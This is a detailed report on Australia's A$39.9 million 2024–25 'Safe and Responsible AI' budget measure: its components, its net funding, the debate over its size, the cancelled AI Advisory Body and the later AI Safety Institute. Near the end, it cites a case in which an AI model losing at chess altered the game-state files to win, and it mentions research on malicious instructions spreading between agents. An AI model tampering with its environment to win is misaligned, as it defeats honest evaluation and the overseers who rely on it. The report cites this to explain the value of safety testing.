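# Australia's A$39.9 million budget measure for safe and responsible AI (2024–25)

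## What the measure was and how it came about

The Australian Government committed A$39.9 million over five years from 2023–24 to a measure called "Supporting Safe and Responsible AI", which it announced in its Budget of 14 May 2024. The money was to move and reshape the National AI Centre, the federal body that helps businesses adopt artificial intelligence (AI), and to fund a permanent panel of outside advisers, work on regulation, and efforts to counter national security risks. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the Industry Department) led the measure, and the minister responsible was Ed Husic. The official text is on page 141 of *Budget Measures* (2024), Budget Paper No. 2.

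### How a budget measure works

A measure is a government decision that changes what the government pays out or takes in. Budget Paper No. 2 lists every measure decided since the last mid-year update, which was in December 2023. The AI measure is a payment measure, meaning it changes operating payments or purchases of non-financial assets. The figures are on a cash basis, so each amount is counted in the year the money moves. Years are Australian financial years, which run from 1 July to 30 June.

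The text of an entry opens with the headline amount, which is the total the government says it will provide. The accompanying table shows net payments, the change in planned spending after subtracting money taken from existing budgets. If a department pays for a new task entirely from money it already has, its row contains only dashes. The Department of Home Affairs and the Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees the government's own use of technology, both have such rows here. The Industry Department also met part of the cost from existing money, so the table adds up to well under $39.9 million.

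The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Portfolio Budget Statements 2024–25* (2024), in which the department explains its funding to Parliament, divides each measure into administered and departmental money. Administered money, such as grants, is money a department handles on behalf of the government or the public, while departmental money covers its own staff and running costs. This measure reduces administered money and increases departmental money, as one would expect when a body moves from an outside agency into the department.

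The measure's "five years" are in practice four, because every component starts in 2024–25. The table's only entry for 2023–24, which had less than seven weeks left on budget night, is a $2.8 million cut in the Industry Department's payments.

### From a business centre to a promise on high-risk AI

The National AI Centre is the oldest part of the package. Australia's previous government, a Liberal–National coalition, released a $124.1 million AI Action Plan in June 2021 and launched the Centre that December, as Electronics Online's *Aus Govt launches National Artificial Intelligence Centre* (2021) reported. A ministerial speech from that year, archived by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, put the budget for the Centre and four related "capability centres" at $53.8 million.

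The Centre sat inside Data61, the data and digital arm of the national science agency CSIRO. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The National Artificial Intelligence Centre is launched*, its job was to coordinate the country's AI expertise, attract investment, and connect small and medium businesses with people and tools. The first director, Stela Solar, came from an AI sales and strategy post at Microsoft. The Centre existed to get more firms using AI, not to regulate it, but in 2024 it became part of the largest item in a package with "safe and responsible" in its title.

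Labor won office in May 2022, and its May 2023 Budget widened the National AI Centre's role. The measure *Growing Australia's Critical Technologies Industries* provided $101.2 million over five years to help businesses take up quantum technology and AI, funded by redirecting money within the industry portfolio. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources put the AI share at $41.2 million. Of this, $17 million went to the AI Adopt program, which offered grants of $3 million to $5 million to organisations that would match the money and run support centres for smaller businesses. Another $21.6 million was to expand the Centre, on top of $8 million from the 2021–22 Budget, according to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). The 2024 measure also includes a figure of $21.6 million.

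So far the government had paid for adoption. It opened the question of rules on 1 June 2023, when Husic, in *Safe and responsible AI*, released a discussion paper on whether Australia's existing safeguards were good enough. The law firm Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* (2023) reproduces all 20 of its questions. Some asked which uses of AI, if any, the government should ban outright, with social scoring and facial recognition as examples. The last asked whether a risk-based approach should be voluntary or mandatory, and whether it should apply to those who develop AI, those who deploy it, or both. (A risk-based approach is one where duties grow with the harm a system could do.)

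The government's discussion paper gave an economic reason for considering AI regulation. As a Senate committee summarised it in the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, Australians were slow to adopt AI, partly because they did not trust it, so the country needed to look at its regulation. On this view, regulation would support adoption. The 2024 measure reflects the same idea, as its stated purpose is to support the "adoption and use" of AI in a safe and responsible manner.

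The discussion paper did not set out to consider national security, intellectual property or the labour market, among other subjects, according to its record at APO, an online library of Australian policy documents. The budget measure followed within a year and covers two of these subjects, with money for national security and for a review of copyright law.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals, and heard from 345 people at a virtual town hall and more than 200 at roundtables. Submitters broadly agreed that voluntary commitments by companies would not be enough for systems capable of causing harm. Industry groups mostly wanted the government to strengthen existing laws or issue guidance on them, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws, or a dedicated AI Act like the one the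 European Union was then completing.

The government published its interim response on 17 January 2024. It accepted that current law probably does not do enough to prevent harm from AI before it happens, and it undertook to consult on "the case for and the form of" mandatory guardrails for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. A guardrail here is a legal duty. The Australian Government sorted the possible duties under the headings of testing, transparency and accountability:

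- Testing could mean checks before and after release, some of them by independent experts, and continuing audits.
- Transparency could mean telling people when they are dealing with AI, or publishing information about the data behind a model.
- Accountability could mean giving named roles responsibility for safety, and training the people who build or deploy the systems.

The government intended low-risk uses to continue "largely unimpeded". It also saw a need to consider specific duties for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Overseas companies build these models, and Australian firms put them into their products.

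The government's commitment to mandatory safeguards was weaker than it sounded. In one passage it described its immediate focus as "considering what mandatory safety safeguards are appropriate", which implies that there would be some. In a later passage the focus was "considering whether mandatory safeguards are appropriate", which allows for none. The response also left open whether the duties would come through amendments to existing laws or a new Act, and how Australia would define "high-risk". The discussion paper had suggested impacts that were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", with robot surgery and self-driving cars as examples, whereas the European Union had listed specific uses. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic likewise said the government was "now considering" mandatory guardrails, but added that Australians wanted stronger ones for higher-risk AI.

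The government planned three immediate steps. The National AI Centre would work with industry on a voluntary AI Safety Standard, the Industry Department would look into voluntary labels and watermarks for AI-generated material, and a temporary expert group would advise on the guardrails. Many submissions had also asked for a permanent advisory body, but the government wrote only that it "may be considered in future".

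The temporary AI Expert Group first met on 2 February 2024 and was to run until 30 June. *New artificial intelligence expert group* (Husic, 2024) lists its 12 members, eight of them professors. The members included the CSIRO chief scientist Bronwyn Fox, the computer scientist Toby Walsh, the legal scholars Jeannie Paterson and Kimberlee Weatherall, and Terri Janke, an authority on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property.

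The group's terms of reference went further than the interim response. According to the terms quoted in the Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024), the experts were to help "develop options for mandatory guardrails", and setting up a permanent expert body was now "the Government's intention". Because the group was due to disband at the end of June, the May Budget was the obvious place to fund a successor.

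### What the money was for

| Component | Amount | Period | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshaped National AI Centre and AI Advisory Body | $21.6 million | Four years from 2024–25 | June 2028 |
| AI policy, regulation and reviews of existing law | $15.7 million | Two years from 2024–25 | June 2026 |
| National security risks from AI | $2.6 million | Three years from 2024–25 | June 2027 |
| Government's own use of AI | No added money | No stated period | – |

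The largest component funded the National AI Centre's work and its move from CSIRO to the Industry Department, with the AI Advisory Body alongside it. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Budget 2024-25* (2024), the aim was to bring AI policy, programs and outreach together and to make the Centre the government's "flagship organisation" for dealing with industry. The department gives the period for this component as five years, while Budget Paper No. 2 gives four, but the amount is the same. The move made some sense, because the interim response had already given the Centre the job of writing the voluntary safety standard, and the officials working on mandatory rules were in the department. But it also put a body meant to promote AI in the same department as the people deciding how to restrain it.

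The government never appointed the AI Advisory Body, which was to take over from the Expert Group. On budget night AAP, the national newswire, reported that the body's first job would be to identify high-risk uses of AI, which the interim response had left undefined. Budget Paper No. 2 does not divide the $21.6 million between the Centre and the body, so the body's intended cost is unclear.

Another $2.6 million was for countering threats that AI poses to national security, but Budget Paper No. 2 gives no further detail. The money probably belonged to Home Affairs, since that department was to meet part of the measure's cost from its existing budget and its row shows no net payment. Although the discussion paper had set security aside, many submissions raised it, with concerns ranging from AI-assisted cyberattacks to disinformation.

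The Digital Transformation Agency was to write and implement policies to make the government an "exemplar" in its use of AI. Submissions had asked for this too. The agency had to pay for the work from its existing resources.

That leaves the $15.7 million for policy, the part closest to regulation. It covered "industry analytical capability", the coordination of AI policy across government, and work to review and strengthen existing rules on health care, consumer protection and copyright. The choice of those three areas was no accident, or at least it matches the interim response closely. Submissions had identified at least ten bodies of law that might need updating, and the government had picked out three sets of examples:

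- in consumer law, whether someone who uses AI to make a deepfake can be liable for misleading conduct;
- in health and privacy law, whether AI models could put patients' safety at risk;
- in copyright law, how developers may use creative work to train generative AI, and what remedies its owners have.

The payments table fits this reading. For 2024–25, it lists $1.5 million each for the Treasury, which is responsible for consumer law, and the Department of Health and Aged Care, and $1.2 million for the Attorney-General's Department, which handles copyright. The Industry Department separately listed $8.5 million over two years to build its capacity to lead the government's AI agenda. If that sum is part of the $15.7 million, as the matching dates suggest, about $3 million is not itemised.

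The link to mandatory rules comes from page 16 of the Portfolio Budget Statements, where the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that the government was "developing a pathway to mandate guardrails" that would cover high-risk AI from design through to use. The Budget Paper No. 2 entry does not use the words "guardrails" or "high-risk". The department wrote that the government would also strengthen existing laws in priority areas and develop a safety standard, and added that AI could cause harm without appropriate regulation. This was firmer than the interim response of four months earlier, which had left open whether mandatory safeguards were appropriate, but it came with no bill or date. The next step was the set of ten guardrails that the department released for comment in September 2024.

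The policy funding was due to end on 30 June 2026, two years before the Centre's, and the funding for the legal reviews covered only the measure's first year. The measure had no funding line for a regulator to enforce new duties. Ministers would therefore have needed a further budget decision as well as a law to have mandatory guardrails in force beyond mid-2026.

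## How much money it was, and whether it was enough

Public argument about the measure in May 2024 was mostly about its size. On budget night the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which says it represents about 90 per cent of the country's technology workers, expressed "profound disappointment". The AIIA (2024) averaged the $39.9 million over five years, to $8 million a year, and called the sum "negligible" beside the billions that Canada and Singapore had recently committed. The accounts show that only $15.7 million of the total was additional spending, which strengthens the AIIA's complaint about the amount. Its comparison with other countries is much weaker than that complaint.

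### What each side argued

The AIIA objected to the purpose of the money as well as the amount. It argued that Australia had underinvested in AI for several years while concentrating on regulation, and that "not one dollar" of the measure would go to industry to build local capability. Its chief executive, Simon Bush, warned that Australia risked becoming "increasingly uncompetitive and unproductive". The strongest version of the argument is that the gains from AI come from firms using it, that Australian firms were slow to start, and that regulation alone would not lead them to adopt it faster.

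The charge of repeated underinvestment has some basis. The May 2023 Budget replaced the previous government's AI Action Plan, which Brookes, in *Govt backs quantum and AI industries with $101m*, calculated had effectively cut planned AI spending by about $30 million. Several of the old programs had failed to distribute their funding, and the savings helped pay for new quantum programs. A year later, InnovationAus' *‘We will lose out’* reported dismay among AI leaders at a budget with no new industry funding for AI.

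The AIIA's complaint in May was about what the government had left out, and it did not oppose rules. In September 2024, when the government proposed its mandatory guardrails, the AIIA (2024) welcomed them and urged ministers to introduce them before the next election.

Other industry bodies were less critical. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, quoted the society's president, Helen McHugh, as "pleased" with the funding but concerned that businesses, governments and society needed more help with the technology. DIGI, whose members include Apple, Google, Microsoft, Meta and TikTok, welcomed the spending on industry analysis and policy coordination, and did not ask for more in the statement Information Age quoted. This is unsurprising, because companies of that size have little need for Australian grants but a large stake in how Australia writes its rules.

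The fullest defence of the measure came from Jones, a columnist at the business news site SmartCompany. In *The government was right to bankroll safe AI in the budget*, Jones argued that law always trails technology and that the gap was now dangerous because firms were putting AI into areas such as health and law. Jones cited a Slack survey in which 60 per cent of Australian executives felt a high degree of urgency to adopt AI, while only 35 per cent of employees had received any guidance on it, compared with 43 per cent worldwide. In Jones's view, Australia lacked guidance and regulation, so the government was right to pay for them first, "so long as it doesn't result in years of consultations with no action".

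Jones also reported industry reactions. Ryan Black, the Tech Council's acting chief executive, called the measure good for business and consumer confidence, but he too wanted a comprehensive plan for developing and adopting AI. Jordan Taylor-Bartels, who runs the company Prophet, wanted money for AI developed by Australians.

Husic answered the critics at the launch of the proposed guardrails on 5 September 2024, when a reporter told the minister that comparable countries were investing heavily in their own AI industries and regulating in the background. Husic replied, in *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, that about 500 Australian firms were already developing AI and could seek support from the Industry Growth Program, grants for research partnerships, or the National Reconstruction Fund, the government's $15 billion investment fund. The fund had a $1 billion target for critical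 technologies. Husic also said that nothing was stopping a firm from building an Australian large language model, but that it would take a major investment, and that OpenAI had raised its billions mainly from private sources.

The reporter then cited two AI researchers, Anton van den Hengel and Toby Walsh, as saying Australia was massively underinvesting. Walsh was a member of Husic's expert group. Husic said, "I don't think a billion dollars is anything to sneeze at."

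The billion dollars was a target for critical technologies in general, so AI firms had to compete for it with firms working on other critical technologies. The fund also invests through loans, shares and guarantees, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, so a firm needs a proposal that will earn a return. The Industry Growth Program was larger than the whole AI measure, at $392.4 million in the department's summary of the 2023 Budget, but it was for small firms and start-ups generally. Husic showed that AI firms could apply for public money, but he gave no figure for how much they had received.

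### How much of it was new

The AIIA's figure of $8 million a year is the full $39.9 million divided by five. In the Australian Government's payments table, the entries for 2023–24 to 2027–28 add up to $15.7 million, or about $3.1 million a year (−2.8, 10.6, 3.1, −0.8 and 5.6, in millions of dollars). The other $24.2 million came from money that departments already had.

The table below reconciles the two totals. Its first and fifth rows come from page 24 of the 2024–25 Portfolio Budget Statements of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

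| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Industry Department: departmental funding gained | 33.1 |
| Treasury, Health and Attorney-General's Department | 4.2 |
| Remainder, apparently security work paid for by Home Affairs | 2.6 |
| **Headline amount** | **39.9** |
| Industry Department: administered funding withdrawn | −21.6 |
| Cost that Home Affairs apparently absorbed | −2.6 |
| **Net payments** | **15.7** |

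The Home Affairs rows are an inference, though a fairly safe one. Subtracting the other departments' amounts from the $39.9 million total leaves $2.6 million, exactly the sum announced for national security risks.

The net total equals the $15.7 million announced for AI policy, regulation and legal reviews because the Industry Department gave up $21.6 million in administered funding, the same amount as the component for the National AI Centre and the AI Advisory Body. The match doesn't mean that the policy component was the new money and everything else was old. Funding for that component ended in June 2026, but $5.6 million of the net total falls in 2027–28, when only the Centre and the advisory body still had money under the measure.

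The withdrawn $21.6 million came out of existing AI funding, which fell by 29 per cent. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Portfolio Budget Statements* (2023), planned spending on "Artificial Intelligence Initiatives" was $75.7 million over the four years to 2026–27. In the following year's statements it was $54.1 million. The yearly reductions of $2.6 million, $6.4 million, $6.4 million and $6.2 million equal the amounts that the measure withdrew in each year.

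It is harder to establish whether this money had been set aside for the CSIRO-run Centre. According to Brookes, the budget line covered both the Centre's extension and help for small firms adopting AI, and the department's tables do not split it between the two. But the government's interim response of January 2024 had put the 2023 Budget's funding to expand the Centre at $21.6 million, the same amount. The simplest explanation is that the government took back what it had set aside for the Centre at CSIRO and gave it to the department so that the department could run the Centre. This is a guess based on the matching amounts, and some of the money may have come from the support for small firms.

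If the guess is right, the move gave the Centre no increase in funding. The old funding ran to June 2027 and the new funding to June 2028, so the same $21.6 million had to last a year longer and also pay for an advisory body.

The accounts are also relevant to the AIIA's claim of "not one dollar" for industry. The measure reduced funding for the department's AI programs, while the department's own running costs rose by $33.1 million. If the withdrawn money had been going to CSIRO, though, firms lost no grants through the cut.

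### Comparisons with other countries

Critics of the budget cited much larger commitments by other countries. The AIIA put Canada's at $2.7 billion and Singapore's at $5 billion. InnovationAus' *Husic defends govt's track record on AI investment* gave the same figure for Canada and $10.4 billion for South Korea, but only $1.1 billion for Singapore. The two Singapore figures differ more than fourfold, so they are not much use as a benchmark. Canada is a better one because the sources agree on its figure and InnovationAus described its economy as comparable to Australia's. Canada's $2.7 billion is about 68 times the Australian measure.

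Judging by how they were described, the Canadian and Singaporean sums were mainly for building AI. InnovationAus called Canada's an investment "to boost national capability in AI", and the AIIA used similar words for both countries. The AIIA gave only totals and did not separate computing, support for firms, and policy or safety work. Australia's measure paid for officials, advisers, legal reviews and a centre that helps businesses adopt AI. Comparing it with the Canadian total shows that Australia had no comparable program of investment in May 2024, but not that Australia was spending too little on making AI safe, which was the measure's stated aim.

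Government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks are a closer comparison. Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI on a budget*, reported figures raised at a Senate hearing in June 2026 of $120 million a year for the United Kingdom's institute and $50 million over five years for Canada's. The article did not specify the currency, but *Red warning light*, from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, also put Canada's funding at around A$50 million. It put Singapore's at around A$11 million a year.

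Canada was spending about $10 million a year on its safety institute, a tiny fraction of the $2.7 billion. Australia's policy component came to nearly $8 million a year for two years. Canada has about one and a half times Australia's population, so on this basis the two countries spent similar amounts per person. The United Kingdom spent far more than either.

The sums are similar, but they paid for different things. The Australian money went on coordinating policy and reviewing laws. None of the measure's published components was for technical safety research or for testing AI models, which takes engineers and computing power. Australia later funded its own institute, with $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*.

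The complaints on record from AI safety advocates came after May 2024 and concerned other budgets. In January 2025 the advocacy group Good Ancestors asked the Treasury to pay for a safety institute. Its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) argued, largely on economic grounds, that Australians were unusually worried about AI and that an institute that dealt with their concerns would speed up adoption. DevX quoted John Pane, chair of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, on what appears to have been the March 2025 Budget: "Nothing for AI safety. Zip. Zero. Zilch." Applied to the 2024 measure, that would have been accurate about technical work but unfair overall, because the measure did pay for work on regulation.

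### Comparisons within the same budget

The AIIA's *2024-25 Federal Budget Briefing* (2024) lists $466.4 million in equity and loans for PsiQuantum to build a quantum computer in Queensland, nearly twelve times the $39.9 million for safe and responsible AI. The law firm Mallesons' *Federal Budget May 2024-25* (2024) includes the PsiQuantum funding in a $1.7 billion total over ten years for innovation, science and digital capabilities.

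The two sums are different kinds of spending. The government gets shares and a right to repayment in return for its equity and loans, so it may eventually recover that money or even make a profit, but it will not recover what it pays officials to write AI policy. Still, the PsiQuantum deal shows that the government does make large investments in individual technologies, and that in May 2024 it chose quantum computing. An unwillingness to make such investments is therefore a weak excuse for the size of the AI measure. InnovationAus made much the same observation about the government's priorities on budget night, reporting that it had put quantum and clean energy at the centre of its industry policy.

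The measure was meant to prepare rules, so it is better compared with the same budget's spending on other rules. The headline figures below come from the Australian Government for media and vehicles, and from the AIIA's briefing for scams.

| Purpose | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy, regulation and legal reviews | $15.7 million over two years | $7.9 million |
| Modernising media regulation | $22.6 million over five years | $4.5 million |
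| Administering and enforcing anti-scam codes | $37.3 million over four years | $9.3 million |
| Regulator and related work for a vehicle efficiency standard | $84.5 million over five years | $16.9 million |

By this standard, the AI money looks reasonable for working out what the rules should be. It was more per year than the government gave to media reform, which included new rules for internet-connected televisions and for sport on free-to-air channels. The two more expensive items went to bodies that would apply rules to companies, and the vehicle regulator also received $12.6 million a year with no end date. The AI measure funded no such body, so it was not enough to enforce the rules.

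### Industry investment or the cost of making rules

Husic and the AIIA disagreed about what the measure was for more than about the figures. The money was an ordinary sum for designing rules but close to nothing as an investment in Australia's AI industry. Husic more or less conceded the second point in his reply, since every program he named was outside the measure. The government caused some of the confusion by putting a business adoption centre and the work on regulation into one package, which let each side choose the part that suited its case.

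Whether existing money should count depends on the question. For someone running the National AI Centre, $21.6 million pays the same salaries even if it came from another budget line, and the headline figure fairly describes what the government meant to spend on the task. For someone asking whether Australia had decided to do more about AI, only the $15.7 million in new money is relevant. Neither Husic nor the AIIA addressed this distinction directly. Husic defended a measure funded largely from existing money by pointing to other existing money, while the AIIA compared announced totals without considering how much of the Canadian or Singaporean billions was new. Comparing Australia's net figure with another country's headline figure would understate Australia's relative spending. Until someone works out how much of the foreign totals was new, the fair comparison is between headline figures,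 $39.9 million against Canada's $2.7 billion, though they paid for different things.

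## What the money delivered and what was abandoned

The National AI Centre moved into the Industry Department as planned, but the AI Advisory Body never had any members. Tim Ayres, who replaced Ed Husic as industry minister after the May 2025 election, had cancelled it by August. In November the government announced an AI Safety Institute, with separate funding and a different role. The measure's policy funding ended in June 2026, and the department's next budget listed no measure to replace it.

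### The National AI Centre

The Centre's funding under the measure began on 1 July 2024, the start of the financial year. By November 2025 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources was treating the Centre as one of its own units. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), the department's briefing to Ayres on the planned institute, lists the Centre among those consulted, alongside the divisions that run the department's technology and operations. The Centre also hosted National AI Week that month, when ministers announced the institute.

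The Centre still works mainly with business, but the institute, which does not advise the public, has given it a second task. A February 2026 briefing made the Centre the "primary channel" for passing the institute's findings on advanced AI to industry and the public, because the Centre already had the contacts. If the institute finds that a type of AI agent tends to leak data, for example, the Centre is supposed to turn that into guidance a small firm can use.

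This arrangement gives a body that exists to encourage AI use the job of warning about it. Firms may well listen more readily to an organisation they already deal with, but the Centre also has a reason to soften bad news. This is a concern about the design, not evidence of anything the Centre has done.

### Policy work and the three legal reviews

The AI policy coordination that the measure funded continued into 2026. That year, the department compiled the government's response to a Senate inquiry on adopting AI (Australian Government, 2026), consulting Defence, the Prime Minister's department and others.

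The Attorney-General's Department led the copyright review, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Portfolio Additional Estimates Statements 2024-25* (2025) called a "targeted review of copyright law's application to AI". The measure funded the legal reviews for 2024–25 only, but the copyright work continued for most of a year after that funding ended. In May 2026 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources still described the Attorney-General's Department as leading work on the same subject, now as part of the National AI Plan, the government's AI policy of December 2025. Copyright was still in dispute in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

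The government chose to rely on existing laws and regulators for consumer protection and health care. Ayres and Charlton wrote in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that Australia "already has strong, adaptive laws" on consumer rights, online safety and fair competition. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said in *AI Safety Forum*, a July 2026 speech, that the government would pursue AI safety through consumer law, the regulation of medicines and medical devices, and other existing regimes, and would strengthen them "where they need to be". He called this "faster rules, applied by regulators who already understand their sectors".

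This gives existing law a bigger role than it had in 2024, when the government was also preparing mandatory guardrails because it doubted that current law did enough to prevent harm. Charlton is right that a regulator can act sooner under a working law than if it has to wait for a new Act. But if the law only provides a remedy after someone is hurt, acting sooner is of limited use, and the case for relying on existing law depends on the strengthening that Charlton promised.

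### National security and the government's own use of AI

The national security money runs until June 2027, but its budget entry is vague and sets no standard for judging whether the work has been delivered. The Australian AI Safety Institute has since taken on related work. One of its teams deals with Australia's intelligence agencies, and the institute lists the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, as a technical partner.

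The Digital Transformation Agency's policies on AI in government got no added money in 2024, but the mid-year update of December 2025 provided $225.2 million over four years for AI across the public service, according to the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026). That was more than five times the whole 2024 measure. The Department of Finance received $28.9 million of the new money for a central team to speed up adoption. iTnews' *Gov backs its own AI adoption with $225m* reported that each agency also had to appoint the equivalent of a chief AI officer by mid-2026, and that most intended to add the job to an existing executive's duties.

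### How the AI Advisory Body ended

The advisory body got as far as a shortlist. In February 2025 the department told Parliament that the latest mid-year budget update included decisions to establish the body and pay its members. That month Husic asked 12 nominees, chosen from 275 applicants, for the documents needed to appoint them. They then heard nothing for six months, according to Information Age, which drew on documents the government released under a Senate order.

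After Labor won re-election in May 2025, Ayres, who had held responsibilities in the portfolio at the time of the 2024 Budget, took over from Husic. Evans (2026) reported for the ABC, in *AI body suddenly scrapped after 15 months spent finding experts*, that an adviser to Ayres emailed the department on 7 August to ask when it would tell the candidates about "the minister's decision". The department proposed to tell the 12 nominees itself and have its contractor tell everyone else. The minister's office agreed that the department should tell the nominees, but directed it not to inform the other 264 candidates. The adviser wrote that if any of them asked, "we can deal with them on a case-by-case basis".

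The department had spent $188,337 on advertising, recruitment, background checks and independent advice on the fairness of the process. That is about $685 per applicant, or nearly $15,700 per nominee. The sum is small for a government, and the lost time probably mattered more. The temporary AI Expert Group had ended, and the government still had no panel of outside AI experts 15 months after announcing a permanent replacement.

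The public found out in December, four months after the decision. In a written answer to Liberal senator Jane Hume, the department said appointments to the body "will not proceed", according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025). The department would instead rely on "existing mechanisms and targeted consultations" and on the new institute. The National AI Plan, released about a week before that article, did not mention the body.

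Some press coverage overstated what the government had cancelled. Evans called the cancelled body a "$21.6 million AI Advisory Body", but that sum also covered the National AI Centre. The department still gave no separate amount for the body in its February 2025 statements. A panel of a dozen advisers would presumably have cost far less than the Centre, so the cancellation probably didn't affect most of the $21.6 million.

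### The reasons given and the objections

The minister's office prepared answers for officials to give if nominees complained. Officials were to say that the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI" had led the government to reconsider how it obtained expert advice, and that it was hearing from experts through its economic reform roundtables and the Productivity Commission's inquiries. If pressed on why the decision had taken 15 months, they were to say that the search had been rigorous and comprehensive. A spokesperson later told the ABC that a "more dynamic and responsive approach" had superseded the body.

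This explanation has some merit, but it does not account for why the government changed its mind between February and August 2025. A panel with fixed membership may lack the right expert when a new problem appears, and ministers can invite different people to each roundtable. But AI was also changing quickly in February, when Husic was collecting the nominees' documents, and rapid change is usually a reason to have experts on call.

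A likelier reason is that the body had lost its main purpose. Its first job would have been to identify the high-risk uses of AI that mandatory rules would cover, and Evans reported that the government dropped the body as part of a move away from those rules. If so, ministers were already moving away from mandatory rules in August, well before they set out that change in the National AI Plan.

Alex Hawke, the shadow industry minister, said in *LABOR SILENCES BUSINESS AND PANDERS TO UNIONS ON AI* (2025) that the decision had left businesses "voiceless" while Ayres was promising unions a place at the "top table". Hawke described the body as a forum for business to engage with government, but its members were to come from civil society and academia as well as industry. Businesses also kept other routes to government. In April 2026, for example, the department invited industry groups, unions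 and community organisations to information sessions on the institute.

David Pocock, an independent senator, made nearly the opposite complaint, accusing the government of "basically giving us industry lines" and urging it to listen more to independent researchers and civil society. Ayres denied that its approach was light-touch, saying existing laws already applied to harm from AI. Hawke and Pocock can hardly both be right about whom the government favoured, but without the panel, either charge was harder to settle. If there had been a panel with public membership, outsiders could at least have seen who was advising ministers.

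Toby Walsh, who had served on the temporary AI Expert Group, was more worried about harm. He told ABC Radio National that Australia might repeat the mistakes it had made with social media, "possibly on steroids", and miss its chance to prevent some of the damage. This is mainly an argument for regulation, which the advisory body could not have imposed. But the body could have argued for it from inside government, and its cancellation removed one of the few formal places where people like Walsh could do so.

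### The AI Safety Institute

The government announced the institute on 25 November 2025. It has $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26 and then $7.9 million a year with no end date, almost the same yearly amount as the 2024 measure's temporary policy funding. iTnews reported nearly $30 million a year, but the department's table for the Parliament of Australia shows that this is the four-year total.

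The institute is a branch of the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division. The February 2026 briefing gave it four teams:

- Emerging AI Risks follows new developments and the harm that AI is already causing.
- Technical AI Safety Evaluation tests advanced systems and does safety research.
- AI Risk Advisory advises agencies and regulators, and handles contact with outside experts and the intelligence agencies.
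- AI Regulatory Engagement manages requests from the rest of government and tracks whether regulators act on known risks.

None of these teams can order a company to do anything. Officials wrote that the institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body" and has no statutory powers, although ministers had promised three months earlier that it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". The institute can tell a regulator about a problem, and the regulator then has to decide whether an existing law covers it.

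Officials expected the institute to be operating from April 2026 and able to test frontier models in-house by the end of that month. It seems to have started a little late, or in stages. Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, began as its head in May, and a department spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that the team was still "working to establish" it. By July, Charlton described the institute as "up and running" and said it had begun testing frontier models in its first month of operations. He described testing with technical partners, so it is less clear how much the institute could do alone.

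The institute's staff include former employees of the UK's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind. In May 2026 Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods and expertise. One early project, with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, examines what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. False information or malicious instructions given to one agent may spread to others, and no single organisation can see the whole system. In another project, supported by the institute and British partners, CSIRO is studying how people can check the work of very capable AI systems. Charlton expected results later in 2026.

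Kimberlee Weatherall, another former member of the Expert Group, welcomed the institute but doubted that its budget was enough. In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Weatherall (2026) compared it with about A$460 million for the British institute in the UK's 2025 spending review, and reported strong support at the July forum for a much larger Australian budget. Australia does not need to repeat everything the British institute does, especially now that the two share methods, but it still needs local staff and computing power to use those methods, and $7.9 million a year will not pay for much of either.

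### What testing can and cannot replace

Ministers presented the institute as a better way to get expertise than the advisory body, though the two would have done different jobs. Testers run an AI system through set tasks, change the conditions and record what it does, which can reveal behaviour that its developer did not intend or disclose. Charlton gave the example of researchers who set leading models to play against a strong chess engine. When one model was losing, it altered the files that stored the positions of the pieces. A panel that met a few times a year to read reports would be unlikely to discover such behaviour. Government staff can also work with intelligence agencies on material that outside advisers might never see.

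But a government can't decide what to allow from test results alone. Suppose tests showed that an AI agent in a hospital disclosed a patient's details once in every thousand tasks. Whether the hospital should use it would depend on how much the agent helped, how much the disclosures harmed patients and who would compensate them. Doctors, patients and lawyers know more about these questions than a testing team does. Outside advisers can also disagree with ministers in public, whereas the institute's staff are public servants, and the department redacted parts of the briefings it released.

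The institute and a panel of outside advisers could each have reduced a weakness in the other. The institute has no statutory powers, so it cannot compel a company to give it access to an unreleased model and depends on cooperation. Australia has signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and Microsoft, and the institute works with AI companies under agreements of this kind. Outside advisers would have had no better access, but they could have said publicly if a company was withholding too much. The institute consults outsiders, as Charlton promised, but it chooses whom to ask and when. A panel costs little, so the government could probably have afforded both.

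### The 2026–27 Budget

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed no new measure for AI policy or regulation in its statements for the May 2026 Budget, seven weeks before the policy money ran out. One research and innovation measure, whose amounts are unpublished, could include some AI money, though its title does not suggest regulation. The department can also pay policy staff from its ordinary operating budget, so the work may have continued. But its main departmental appropriation was due to fall from $677.0 million to $629.4 million, which left less room to absorb the cost.

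The new AI money in that Budget was for industry. Pollock's *AI Accelerator initiative and Digital ID development win big* (2026) reported up to $70 million in "AI Accelerator" grants, up from the $20 million announced in March. The grants go through existing rounds of the Cooperative Research Centres program, so firms have to apply with research partners. This partly answered the AIIA's 2024 complaint that "not one dollar" would build local capability. The AIIA's *Federal Budget Analysis 2026/27* (2026) called the grants "welcome but modest" and said the government was still paying to use digital tools rather than to build them in Australia.

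The government announced plans for an AI safety regulator in November 2026, six months after the Budget. The institute's funding was not meant to pay for a regulator.

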